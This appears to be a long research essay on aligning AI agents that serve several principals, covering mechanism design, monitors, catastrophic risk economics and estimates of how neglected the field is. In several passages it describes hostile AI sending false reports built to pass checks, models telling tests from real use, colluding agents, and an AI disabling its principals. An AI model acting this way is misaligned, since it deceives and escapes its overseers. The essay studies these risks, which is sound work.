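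The human gets the ideal outcome even though both AI systems have objectives that differ from the human's. The human observes neither the agent's bias nor the right amount, and the monitor doesn't observe the right amount either.

### What the design takes for granted

The monitor is weak at the task but identifies the agent's bias perfectly. If it misjudged the bias, the agent would respond as it does to a lie and sometimes take an extreme action. The bound on the monitor's own bias also has to be right. With *E* at 1.6, a monitor whose true bias was 0.2 would do better by lying.

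The model doesn't treat rewards as an expense to the designer, who can adjust them freely. This assumption fits a developer who sets a numerical reward during training better than it fits a firm that pays for a service. In another part of the paper, several agents hold different beliefs about one another, and the designer can get them to do anything they are capable of. The designer does this by rewarding each agent for a report that fits the others' reports and by offsetting the agent's reasons to disobey. The designer must therefore know what each type of agent believes and be able to make the rewards as large as necessary.

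The model is also static. An agent's single "action" can stand for a long sequence of steps, but the designer can't change the rules after seeing the first few. Bergemann and colleagues leave dynamic versions to later work, along with rules that would deter agents from colluding. A monitor and an agent built from the same AI model might well collude.

The paper makes real progress on one complaint in the 2020 survey. Its agent can do and know more than the designer, and the designer doesn't know how much more. But the designer still has a complete list of the actions any agent might be able to take, and is uncertain only about which of them this agent can take, so the catalyst that consumes the oxygen would have to be on the list. The designer is also perfectly rational and can calculate the best rules, so the model doesn't describe a principal who reasons less well than the agent.

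Enforcement is also still an assumption. A prohibited action carries a reward of minus infinity, so no agent would choose it, but somebody has to enforce the prohibition. The AI agents that METR described in August 2026 coordinated even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

### Other models of an AI that might be misaligned

In several other recent models, a principal must rely on an AI system without knowing whose interests it serves. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, ask how much information a designer should give an AI that is either completely loyal or completely hostile.

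In their example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. The designer gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each treated wrongly. The AI sees an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how many in each group need treatment. The designer can check only that the report adds up to 40% overall.

Suppose the patients who need treatment are exactly those in the smaller group. A loyal AI reports this, and the designer gains an average of 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report passes the check. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0. If the designer can choose only between this attribute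 and no information, and the attribute is that informative, the designer should consult the AI only if it is at least 60% likely to be loyal.

A safer method is to let the AI influence the treatment of only a few patients. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the designer reveals an attribute that only 1% have. Even if the AI claimed that every patient who needs treatment was in the other 99%, they would be only about a quarter of that group, so the designer wouldn't treat the group. The AI can therefore cause the wrong decision for at most 1% of patients. This protection is weaker when about half the patients need treatment, because a small lie can then change the decision for the larger group.

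Like Bergemann and colleagues' spending limits, this method controls the damage without requiring the designer to understand the AI. It depends on reliable historical data, which the designer may not have for a new kind of task.

Fudenberg and Liang also describe a 2024 model by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, in which the principal puts an AI through tests that it can't distinguish from real work. If the AI doesn't remember earlier tests and the principal can run enough of them, the principal gets the ideal result, because a misaligned system either slips and reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. But Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that leading AI systems can distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, which weakens the central assumption that they can't tell the two apart.

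*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) weighs the risk that an AI's values differ from a person's against the benefit of its better judgement. Delegating every decision to an AI requires nearly perfect alignment, but delegating certain kinds of decisions can be sensible even with moderate misalignment, if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the person or can do more.

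*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses competition in place of restrictions. One user consults several AI systems whose providers each have their own aims. In one example, a doctor uses systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system's objective combines the patient's health with getting the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a system, the biases cancel out when the objectives are averaged, which leaves the doctor's own aim.

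More generally, the result requires the user's aim to be close to some weighted sum of the providers' aims. If the user makes a worse decision than she could have made with all the information, the weighted sum of the providers' payoffs is lower than it could be, so at least one provider would gain by telling her everything. In equilibrium, therefore, she does as well as she would with one perfectly aligned system, if such a system could have taught her the best decision.

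Collina and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a less sophisticated user, who reports her beliefs honestly and sometimes chooses the wrong option by mistake, while the providers still act strategically. Models like this, in which the principal is less rational than those she relies on, were hard to find in 2020. Every equilibrium gives her a near-optimal outcome, under somewhat different conditions on what she can learn.

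Encouraging but limited evidence supports the central assumption. Using opinion poll data, Collina and colleagues found that a weighted combination of language models' answers could match a person's answers better than any single model's. This shows that a suitable combination often exists, but not that commercial providers would compete as the theory requires. If every provider shared a bias, such as wanting users to spend more time with AI systems, no weighting would remove it.

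### Adding a second principal

None of these models has several principals with conflicting aims. Bergemann and colleagues model one human, Fudenberg and Liang model one designer, and Collina and colleagues model several providers competing to influence one user.

Recent work on common agency has the opposite gap. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) allows many principals and an agent with private information, but it models them all as standard optimising players, with the agent no more capable than the principals. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) comes a little closer, because its principals know only the average result of each level of effort. For any set of contracts they might offer, there is a set of simple ones, each a fixed sum plus a constant rate per unit of output, that guarantees every principal at least as much. But the theorem doesn't establish that the principals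 would choose such contracts in equilibrium. The paper also assumes that the agent wants only to maximise its pay minus its costs, so it doesn't address an agent that might be hostile.

The two literatures are young or converging slowly. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes the challenges of autonomous AI agents as "only beginning to be addressed", and a model that combines these challenges with conflicting principals may exist outside the work discussed here.

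The weak monitor example shows why the combination matters. Suppose firm 1 writes the menu of rewards and firm 2 supplies the monitor. Firm 1 wants the shared agent to buy *θ*, and firm 2 wants it to buy *θ* + 0.1. The monitor's bias is now its loyalty to firm 2. With the extreme actions on the menu, the monitor reports honestly and the agent buys *θ*, but if the monitor could set the rewards freely, the agent would buy *θ* + 0.1.

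If the firms first agreed to give their losses equal weight, they could act as a single designer aiming for *θ* + 0.05, and the theorem would help them get that result from an agent more capable than either of them. If they wrote separate rules for the same agent, the revelation principle would no longer apply, and neither firm could rely on its own menu because the other's rewards might cancel its effects.

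## Whether the results hold when losses are catastrophic

The menu that keeps a weak monitor honest relies on extreme actions. An innocent error of 0.1 about the agent's bias would trigger one 10% of the time. With one such error in every thousand purchases, the firm should expect 100 extreme actions in a million purchases. It can probably absorb 100 bad orders of raw material. But if the extreme action were shutting down a power grid, even one would be too many, and using that threat to keep the monitor honest could be the system's greatest danger.

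Many other results in economics and game theory also assume that people can survive a loss, pay for it or learn from it. The theorems remain true when losses are catastrophic, but they don't apply because that assumption fails.

### Punishment and learning need a future

The two sellers in the pricing game could keep their prices high because each could punish the other for undercutting. Suppose instead that undercutting drives the other seller out of business for good, so the survivor earns 4 every month instead of 3. Undercutting is then more profitable no matter how patient the sellers are, because nobody is left to punish it. An AI system that had accumulated enough influence to disable its principals, as Christiano fears, would likewise have no principals left who could punish it.

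If undercutting ruined both sellers after one month, the threat of ruin would deter them better than the threat of a price war. A seller that undercut would get 4 once instead of 3 every month, so sellers would keep their prices high if *γ*, the weight they give to next month's profit, were at least 1/4, compared with 1/3 for a price war. But the threat doesn't prevent accidents, and the sellers can't go back to cooperating after one.

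Learning by trial and error only works if the agent survives its errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour and see what works. These guarantees usually concern average regret, which can approach zero even if the agent makes a few enormous mistakes.

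Plaut and colleagues instead want an agent that can ask a mentor for help to have a total probability of catastrophe almost as low as the mentor's. They prove that this is impossible in general, because in the worst case an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But the agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, and if an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea by having the agent use its usual algorithm in familiar situations and ask for help in others.

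The proof assumes a single mentor with a fixed policy. If firm 1 considers an action safe and firm 2 doesn't, somebody has to decide which firm the agent should ask. The agent also becomes only about as safe as its mentor, which is less reassuring if the agent can do things that neither firm understands.

### A million operations

Critch calculated how safe a single operation must be if AI systems will repeat it many times. Suppose they perform it a million times, and any one operation could cause a disaster. If each is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are safe is *p* multiplied by itself a million times. For this to equal 55%,

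*p* = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 1 − 0.598/1,000,000 ≈ 0.9999994,

where 0.598 is minus the natural logarithm of 0.55. Each operation must therefore be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, just to make a disaster slightly less likely than not.

Copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so their failures are probably not independent. If either all the operations fail or none do, a million are as safe as one. If no two ever fail together, the probability that all are safe is 1 − 0.598, or about 40%. So if each operation meets Critch's standard, the probability that all are safe could be anywhere from about 40% to almost 100%. Plaut and colleagues avoid assuming independence by defining each probability as the chance of avoiding catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, whether or not failures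 are independent.

Testing alone can hardly show that a system meets such a high standard. A thousand trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.6 in a million would take about five million trials without a failure, under the same conditions as real use. Critch notes that those conditions keep changing. A contract that leads an agent to behave well 99% of the time may be excellent for a purchasing agent but far too weak for an operation like this.

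### The judgment-proof problem

Liability gives people a reason to avoid harming others, but only up to what they can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 liability than a $30,000 one.

Suppose an AI company has assets of $100 million, and its system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $5 million safety measure would reduce the chance to 0.1%, which would lower the expected harm by $90 million, so the measure is well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than $100 million, so the measure lowers its expected payment by only $0.9 million, and the company doesn't buy it. Without the measure, the company will run the system for any profit above $1 million, although the expected harm is $100 million.

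These figures assume strict liability, under which the company is liable for any harm it causes. Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which a company that took proper care owes nothing, gives a stronger incentive to take care. If the measure cost $950,000, the company would refuse it under strict liability but buy it under the negligence rule, because it would then escape its whole expected payment of $1 million. If the measure cost $5 million, the company would refuse it under either rule. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) adds that some risk-averse people who couldn't pay in full take more care than some who could.

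Insurance could remedy this, but those who can't pay in full have less reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the law makes insurance compulsory and a company's premium equals the expected harm, the company will run its system only if the benefits are greater. But a fully insured company has no financial reason to take safety measures unless the insurer can observe them and lower the premium in return.

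Insurers may find it hard to judge the safety of an AI system whose workings nobody fully understands. They also have limited assets. After human extinction, there would be no courts and no one to compensate. Shavell's other remedies include direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and extending liability to parties who have assets and some control over whoever causes the harm. Extending liability is particularly relevant to an AI agent that owns nothing, because a court can collect only from its provider or its principals.

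### Two firms and a shared risk

Suppose the two firms' shared agent will take a risky shortcut if either firm asks. Each shortcut brings a fixed gain to the firm that asks for it and adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. A disaster would wipe out both firms, each worth $300 million, and cost outsiders $10 billion. The firms would have nothing left to compensate them.

| Whose losses count | Expected cost of one shortcut | Worth taking for $4 million? | Worth taking for $7 million? |
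|---|---|---|---|
| The firm that orders it | $3 million | Yes | Yes |
| Both firms | $6 million | No | Yes |
| Both firms and outsiders | $106 million | No | No |

If a shortcut brings in $4 million, each firm orders one whatever the other does, because the shortcut adds only $3 million to its own expected loss, half of what it adds to the two firms' combined expected loss. When both order one, the chance of disaster is 2%, and each firm gains $4 million but expects to lose $6 million, so both would be better off if neither had. If ten firms of this size shared the agent, each shortcut would add $30 million to their combined expected loss, but the firm ordering it would still count only its own $3 million.

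Common agency theory offers a solution to this part of the problem. If the firms bid for the agent's actions with truthful menus, the agent does whatever has the highest total value for the firms. It therefore takes no shortcuts at $4 million, but takes both at $7 million. The second outcome is efficient for the firms, each of which comes out $1 million ahead, but outsiders expect to lose $200 million.

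Calling the outsiders principals, as LaCroix's broader definition allows, wouldn't help unless they could also bid. Lawyers have paid more attention to such people. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that agency law covers third parties who deal with the agent, as well as the principal and the agent. If the law always favoured principals, they could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones. Limited liability similarly lets the two firms keep the profits from taking a risk while outsiders bear the losses the firms can't cover.

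### The economics of catastrophe

The best-known result in economics on catastrophic losses is Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It concerns fat-tailed risks, where the probability of an outcome falls relatively slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. For example, if a loss ten times as large is always one-tenth as likely, each tenfold step adds the same amount to the expected loss. The total then depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

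Weitzman argues that this problem arises even when the underlying risk has thin tails. People have to estimate from limited data, with few or no disasters in it, how widely outcomes vary, and their uncertainty about the estimate fattens the tail. In his model, as outcomes get worse, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster than the probability of those outcomes falls. The amount people should give up now to secure one unit of future consumption therefore has no upper limit, unless something limits how bad the future can be.

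Weitzman uses the value society places on its own survival to limit the losses an analyst has to consider, but the answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows well. With one set of assumptions, the limit is 99% of consumption. It rises to 99.9% if society values its survival ten times as highly. More data wouldn't remove this sensitivity, but good reasons to believe that the damage is limited would.

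Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to hold in many uncertain situations. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Even if Nordhaus is right, a calculation that ignores the tail may miss most of the expected loss when the worst case is open-ended. But the theorem doesn't show that every conceivable AI disaster justifies unlimited spending.

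Recent models apply similar reasoning to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million that American agencies use for the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which 1% more spending reduces the risk, the risk itself, and the value of a life in years of consumption. With cautious figures, this is

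0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In Jones's full model, the optimal spending to reduce the risk is 15.8% of GDP under the main assumptions and at least 1% in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. Spending is not worthwhile in some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

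How much risk to accept is harder to settle. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who can risk immediate extinction in return for 30% annual growth. The acceptable risk depends on *θ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% if *θ* is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their results table shows a probability of 0.0028.) Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individuals support, but they warn that attitudes to ordinary risks may be a poor guide to attitudes to extinction.

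Longer lives could also change how much risk people would accept. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) reports that people with a *θ* of 2 or 3 would accept a risk of at most 2% for faster growth alone. If AI also halved death rates, even those with a *θ* of 3 would accept about 25%.

### Catastrophe with several principals

None of these models includes several principals who share an agent. Jones has one representative person decide how much to spend, and Growiec and Prettner have one planner choose for everyone. Growiec and Prettner discuss rivalry but don't model it. They suggest that competition will push firms to hand decisions to AI, and that a few political leaders or chief executives who are unusually willing to take risks may decide for everyone else. A brief search for work that combines common agency with catastrophic harm found only legal scholarship. The search was too brief to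 rule out an economic model, but the two literatures appear largely separate.

Combining them would matter because the planner's answer can be very different from the principals'. Critch and Krueger quote an earlier paper by Matheny, which describes extinction risk as a market failure because an individual gets no perceptible benefit from paying to reduce it. For example, at Jones's value of life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs a firm's owner $10 if the owner counts only their own life, but it costs all eight billion people $80 billion.

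For disasters short of extinction, limited liability also leads principals to disregard the worst outcomes. If outsiders stood to lose $10 trillion instead of $10 billion in the two-firm example, neither firm's payoffs would change, and their agent would still take both $7 million shortcuts.

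## How estimates of neglect change with the fields that are counted

Work on shared agents and work on catastrophic losses together make up a large literature, but hardly any of it covers both. How neglected the combined problem looks therefore depends on whether one counts all of this work or only the overlap. Part of the disagreement about whether multi-principal alignment is neglected is likewise about whose work to count, even among people who agree about who is doing what.

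### The widest counts

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson mentions no limit on date or subject for his 2019 count of 234,000 "principal-agent" papers. The count presumably includes papers about managers, doctors and politicians as well as machines, and papers that use the term only once. It may also include medical or chemistry papers in which "principal agent" means the main cause of something. But it misses papers that discuss common agency or moral hazard only under those names, and it doesn't show how many of the papers have more than one principal.

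A second wide count comes from a reader's comment on Hendrycks and Woodside's (2022) list of open problems in AI safety. They gave cooperative AI their top rating for neglectedness because there were "few researchers working in this area". The reader asked what they thought of multi-agent reinforcement learning, on which Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers in 2020 alone.

Both claims could be true. Hendrycks and Woodside rated work that might reduce catastrophic risks from AI and deliberately left out standard topics such as communication between people and robots. The reader's number covers a whole field, whatever the purpose of the work.

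The reader took the number from another paper and didn't give the search term, so the count is hard to repeat. Even the term's spelling could change the count; Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, searched for the field's name both with and without a hyphen. They report that most studies of deep multi-agent learning use Markov games, in which the players' joint actions move the game from one state to the next. Their examples are Pong, predator games and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Studying an agent that learns to play Pong may teach researchers something about learning against an opponent, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whose wishes the agent should serve.

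The two figures also can't be added together, because Hanson's is a total for all years and the reader's is the output of a single year.

### Four nested counts

A fairer comparison would use the same database, year and rules at four levels, each narrower than the last. The table lists suggested search terms for each level, along with the available figures or examples.

| What to count | Possible search terms | Main fault of the search | Evidence available |
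|---|---|---|---|
| All four fields | "principal-agent", "mechanism design", "social choice", "multi-agent reinforcement learning" | Most results have nothing to do with serving several principals | 234,000 papers for the first term by 2019; nearly 10,000 for the last field in 2020 |
| Work in those fields on AI agents | The same terms, plus "AI agent" or "language model" | "Agent" is an everyday word in economics, and older papers say "machine" or "software" | Individual papers, but no total |
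| Multi-agent and multi-principal AI safety | "cooperative AI", "multi-agent safety", "pluralistic alignment" | Researchers have no common name for the subject | "Few researchers" in cooperative AI in 2022 |
| Several principals with trained agents | "multi-principal" or "multi-user", plus "language model" | Many relevant papers use neither term | A few known examples |

A brief search found no published counts that measure the three narrower levels in the same way, so it isn't clear how steeply the numbers fall from one level to the next. Each level also fits inside the one before it only if work from other fields is excluded. For example, a lawyer who studies agents with several principals belongs in the fourth level but not in the first.

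Classifying a paper by level often requires reading it. Bergemann and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project for a grant, so economists are already receiving public money to study AI agents. Their paper belongs at the second level, and arguably at the third because parts of it involve several AI agents, but not at the fourth because it has only one human designer.

Yang and colleagues' paper testing language models with several users does belong there, as does the 2018 paper in which Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple shared agent. A title search for "multi-principal" would miss both.

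Critch's assessment of robustness research shows how much neglect can vary within one field. In 2020, he gave research on making AI robust to changing conditions only 3/10 for neglect, because companies can't sell products that lack this robustness. But he thought the field paid too little attention to how human institutions stay robust. A paper on that subject by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich had only eight citations, and Critch saw few others.

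Counting people instead of papers doesn't remove the ambiguity. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several counts of people who were working explicitly on AI safety around 2020:

- 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a research website, since late 2018, and the essay's author knew 37 of them to be full-time researchers.
- A review of research from 2019 covered about 110 researchers.
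- An email group had 400 members, nearly all of them junior.
- A public database listed 778 people, including many who were inactive or worked on other risks.

The highest count is 21 times the lowest, and every count covers all of AI safety, of which multi-principal work was only a part. The essay also quotes an estimate that AI safety received $9.09 million. That estimate left out anyone working on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. By contrast, the author put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000.

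More recent counts sort researchers by topic. According to a summary of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the largest technical areas of AI safety were miscellaneous empirical research, the safety of language models, and interpretability, which is the study of how models work inside. Multi-agent safety isn't on that list, although the miscellaneous category may include some of it.

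All these counts probably miss people in companies. The staff who decide how a commercial model should rank its developer, operator and user are working on a multi-principal problem, even if they publish nothing. One reader of the forum essay objected on similar grounds that it had left out commercial work. The author agreed that industry mattered more than academia, even though companies published only about a tenth as many AI papers.

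### From a count to the value of one more researcher

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours turned importance, tractability and neglectedness into a formula. The good that one extra researcher does is

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra researcher).

The three factors measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The terms that appear twice cancel, leaving the good done per extra researcher. If *R* researchers already work on the problem, adding one more increases their number by a fraction 1/*R*, so the neglectedness factor is 100 times as large for a field of 100 researchers as for a field of 10,000.

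People using this scheme usually treat the tractability factor as constant. That is exactly right only if returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. Going from 100 to 200 researchers would then achieve as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. If total progress is *k* ln *R*, where *R* is the number of researchers, one more researcher adds about *k*/*R*.

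Neighbouring fields enter through *R*. A relevance weight is the share of a field's work, from 0 to 1, that counts as work on the problem. If *D* people work on the problem directly, and neighbouring fields have *N*₁, *N*₂ and so on researchers with weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, then

*R* = *D* + *w*₁*N*₁ + *w*₂*N*₂ + …

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people work directly on multi-principal alignment and 10,000 work in neighbouring fields, and that we give each of those fields the same weight.

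| Relevance weight | *R* | Value of one more direct researcher, compared with weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 110 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1,100 | 9% |
| 1 | 10,100 | 1% |

People who point to the size of existing fields are in effect giving neighbouring work a weight near 1, and those who call the problem neglected are giving it a weight near 0. The estimate of neglect is about 100 times as large at a weight of 0 as at a weight of 1. Counting only 1% of neighbouring work as relevant is enough to halve the higher estimate.

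Neighbours matter as much in total as direct researchers when each neighbour is given a weight of *D*/*N*, here 100/10,000, or 0.01. With 100,000 neighbours, this weight would be 0.001. The larger the neighbouring fields, the more precisely their relevance must be known.

In practice the weights would differ between fields. Suppose the 10,000 neighbours are 5,000 economists weighted at 0.001, 3,000 researchers in multi-agent learning at 0.01, and 2,000 people in social choice at 0.05. These fields add 5, 30 and 100 to *R*, which is the reverse of how an unweighted headcount would rank them.

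The weight also affects the value of persuading someone to change subject. A researcher with weight *w* who switches to direct work adds only 1 − *w* to *R*, because the old work already counted for *w*. Switching therefore adds 0.99 if the weight is 0.01, and nothing if it is 1.

*R* can also measure accumulated work instead of people working now. Suppose the 100 direct researchers have each worked for 5 years and the 10,000 researchers in neighbouring fields for 40. If neighbouring work has a weight of 0.01, the direct work comes to 500 person-years and the neighbouring work to 4,000, so the direct share falls from a half to a ninth. Accumulated work seems the better measure for theory, since a theorem from 1986 is still true. It is less suitable for tests of language models, because the tests lose much of their value when companies replace the models.

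### Estimating the relevance weight

The author of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimated relevance by multiplying rough shares. Let *C* be the share of AI research on making systems more capable, and *S* the share on making current systems safe. *CS* is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, and *SL* is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with controlling much more advanced AI. The relevant share of the field is

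*C* × *CS* × *SL* + *S* × *SL*.

The author then counted each unit of this work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI. For example, if *C* is 90%, *S* 10%, *CS* 5% and *SL* 10%, the relevant share is 1.45%, which the discount reduces to 0.29%. At that rate, 84,000 academics would contribute as much as about 240 direct researchers, or 24 if *SL* were 1%. The author considered the parameters very uncertain, but was much more confident that the field contributes than in any particular estimate of how much.

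Principal-agent theory could be weighted the same way, by multiplying the share of its papers that have several principals by the share of those whose results carry over to trained agents. If the shares were 5% and 20%, the weight would be 0.01. The second share is much harder to estimate, because it depends on whether trained agents satisfy the theorems' assumptions.

A more direct method is to have two people read a random sample of a field's papers and independently score each from 0 to 1 by how much it would help someone working on the two firms' problem. The average score is the weight. But the sample must be large if few papers are relevant. If 3 papers in a sample of 300 are relevant, the estimate is 0.01, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.029. With 100 direct researchers and 10,000 neighbours, *R* could then be anywhere from about 120 to 390. If none of the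 300 is relevant, the weight could still be as high as 0.01.

Tracing citations is quicker. One counts the neighbouring field's papers that are cited in work addressing the problem directly, then divides by the field's total output. If direct papers cited 50 of the 10,000 papers that multi-agent learning researchers published in a year, the weight for that year would be around 0.005. This estimate would be too high because some of the citations would be made only out of courtesy.

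Citations also miss useful work that nobody has noticed. Critch and Russell didn't cite Robert Wilson's paper on syndicates, so tracing their citations would have given it a weight of zero. A reader who knew both papers would have scored it much higher.

Comments on the forum essay allow a rough estimate based on expert judgement. One commenter guessed that researchers who worked explicitly on AI safety did about 70% of the useful safety work, weighted by value. If academics in the rest of AI did the other 30%, they contributed three-sevenths as much as the 110 explicit researchers, or the work of about 47 more. Dividing that by 84,000 to 103,000 academics gives each one roughly 1/2,000 of the weight of an explicit researcher.

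At that weight, 10,000 neighbours would add only 5 to *R*. But that weight is a guess about AI safety in general, by someone who thought the problem required "really focused attention". Common agency theory is about several principals by definition, so it should get a much higher weight than an average AI paper. Most of multi-agent learning probably deserves a lower weight than common agency, since its models usually contain no principals.

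Another commenter asked how much less useful research is when the people doing it aren't aware of the catastrophic risk it might reduce. The commenter thought the loss might be only 10% but wouldn't be very surprised by 98%. Such research would get a weight of 0.9 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, a difference of a factor of 45.

Experts' estimates for particular fields vary just as widely. A third commenter believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions was irrelevant to existential safety because it did little to show how models really work. Critch thought that MIRI's small staff produced about half the world's progress in agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents and their decisions. If he was right, a headcount would greatly understate MIRI's contribution.

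### Counting the neighbours once

80,000 Hours usually leaves neighbouring fields out when it scores neglectedness. According to guidance quoted in the comments on the essay, it counts only direct effort because indirect effort is hard to measure. It accounts for indirect effort when it scores tractability, which it calls solvability.

The two methods agree if people apply them consistently. In the example with a weight of 0.01, *R* is 200, so one more researcher is worth *k*/200 under the first method. Under 80,000 Hours' method, the neglectedness factor is 1/100, because there are 100 direct researchers. But hiring one more of them raises total relevant work by only 0.5%, so the tractability factor is *k*/2. Multiplying the two factors gives *k*/200 again.

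Mixing the methods leads to errors. The estimated value of a newcomer doubles if we count only the 100 direct researchers but assume that 1% more of them would advance the whole problem as much as 1% more of everyone. It halves if we include the neighbours in *R* and then lower the tractability score because they are already solving the problem.

Counting neighbouring fields also changes the ranking of problems less than it may seem. Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, noted that most problems have such fields, so AI safety falls in the ranking only if it receives more spillover than other problems do. Another commenter said it would be strange to claim that animal welfare isn't neglected just because so many academics study animals. Todd did expect a larger correction for problems that look very small, as multi-principal alignment does at the narrowest level. The essay's author replied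 that the absolute amount of work still matters to people deciding what to do, because they need to know whether thousands of other researchers are about to enter the field.

### What a count leaves out

Even a perfect value for *R* would only indirectly measure how much one more researcher could achieve. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, distinguishes three definitions of a neglected problem: more resources would lead to more promising work on it, one cares about it much more than the rest of society does, or few people and little money go to it. Only the first is close to what a researcher or funder needs to know. Oesterheld expects that most people use the other two because they are easier to measure.

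Estimating the value of more work from a headcount requires a curve that relates progress to resources, and Oesterheld argues that these curves differ in both scale and shape. To illustrate scale, suppose *R* researchers solve a share *R*/(*R* + *H*) of a problem, where *H* is the number needed to solve half of it. Two problems each have 100 researchers, but *H* is 100 for the first and 10,000 for the second. An extra researcher solves about 0.25% of the first problem and 0.01% of the second, a difference of about 25 times despite the equal headcounts.

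Nobody knows *H* for multi-principal alignment. A hundred people might make a lot of progress if the main task is to check which theorems from common agency apply to trained models, but they might barely start if the work also requires new institutions or a theory of agents more capable than their principals.

Estimating neglect also requires deciding the scope of a cause before counting the work on it, and considering future work as well as present work. A field with 100 researchers now and 1,000 expected in five years offers a new researcher a different opportunity from one that will stay at 100. Someone who joins a growing field early may influence what the others do, but the others would soon have produced some of the same results anyway.

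*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another forum essay, objects that diminishing returns aren't enough to make neglected problems good ones to work on. They would be enough if funders spread resources at random, but funders are at least somewhat thoughtful. Suppose an extra researcher is worth 100/*R* on problem A and 10/*R* on problem B, where *R* is the number of researchers already on that problem. Sensible funders with 110 researchers would assign 100 to A and 10 to B. B would then look ten times as neglected as A, but an extra researcher would be worth 1 on either.

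This objection is weaker if people avoid a problem for reasons unrelated to its value. Economists choose questions that journals will publish, and companies pay for research that helps them sell products. Critch's account of the incentives in each field suggests that few people have compared multi-principal alignment with the alternatives and found it less valuable. But some, such as Christiano, have made the comparison and chosen other work, so the small size of the field is still some evidence that work on multi-principal alignment is less valuable.

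*Against neglectedness* criticises the use of percentages in 80,000 Hours' formula. The percentage by which someone increases a field's resources depends on what other people have already contributed, so it can be higher even when the person contributes less. Someone who works full-time in a field of 100 increases its resources by 1%, whereas someone who works half-time in a field of 10 increases them by 5%. If returns are logarithmic, the half-time researcher achieves more, other things being equal. The objection shows that the formula assumes a particular rate of diminishing returns, which people seldom have data to support.

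The formula also breaks down in an empty field, where adding the first researcher is an infinite percentage increase. Counting researchers in neighbouring fields, weighted by relevance, partly avoids this. With no direct researchers and 10,000 neighbouring researchers at a weight of 0.001, *R* is 10, so the value of the first direct researcher is finite.

### When large neighbours help a newcomer

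The calculations so far treat work in neighbouring fields as a substitute for direct work, so more of it always makes an additional researcher less valuable. That work may instead make the additional researcher more productive.

Šimčikas (2020) came to the view in his title, *A cause can be too neglected*, by thinking about little-known animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of fish used as bait. He had seen it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on them, but then noticed the disadvantages of starting from nothing. The first people to work on a problem have no mentors or earlier research to build on, and they have to persuade funders who have never heard of the problem to care about it. He presents this as a minor argument against taking up new causes, and thinks the value of learning how promising a cause is could outweigh it.

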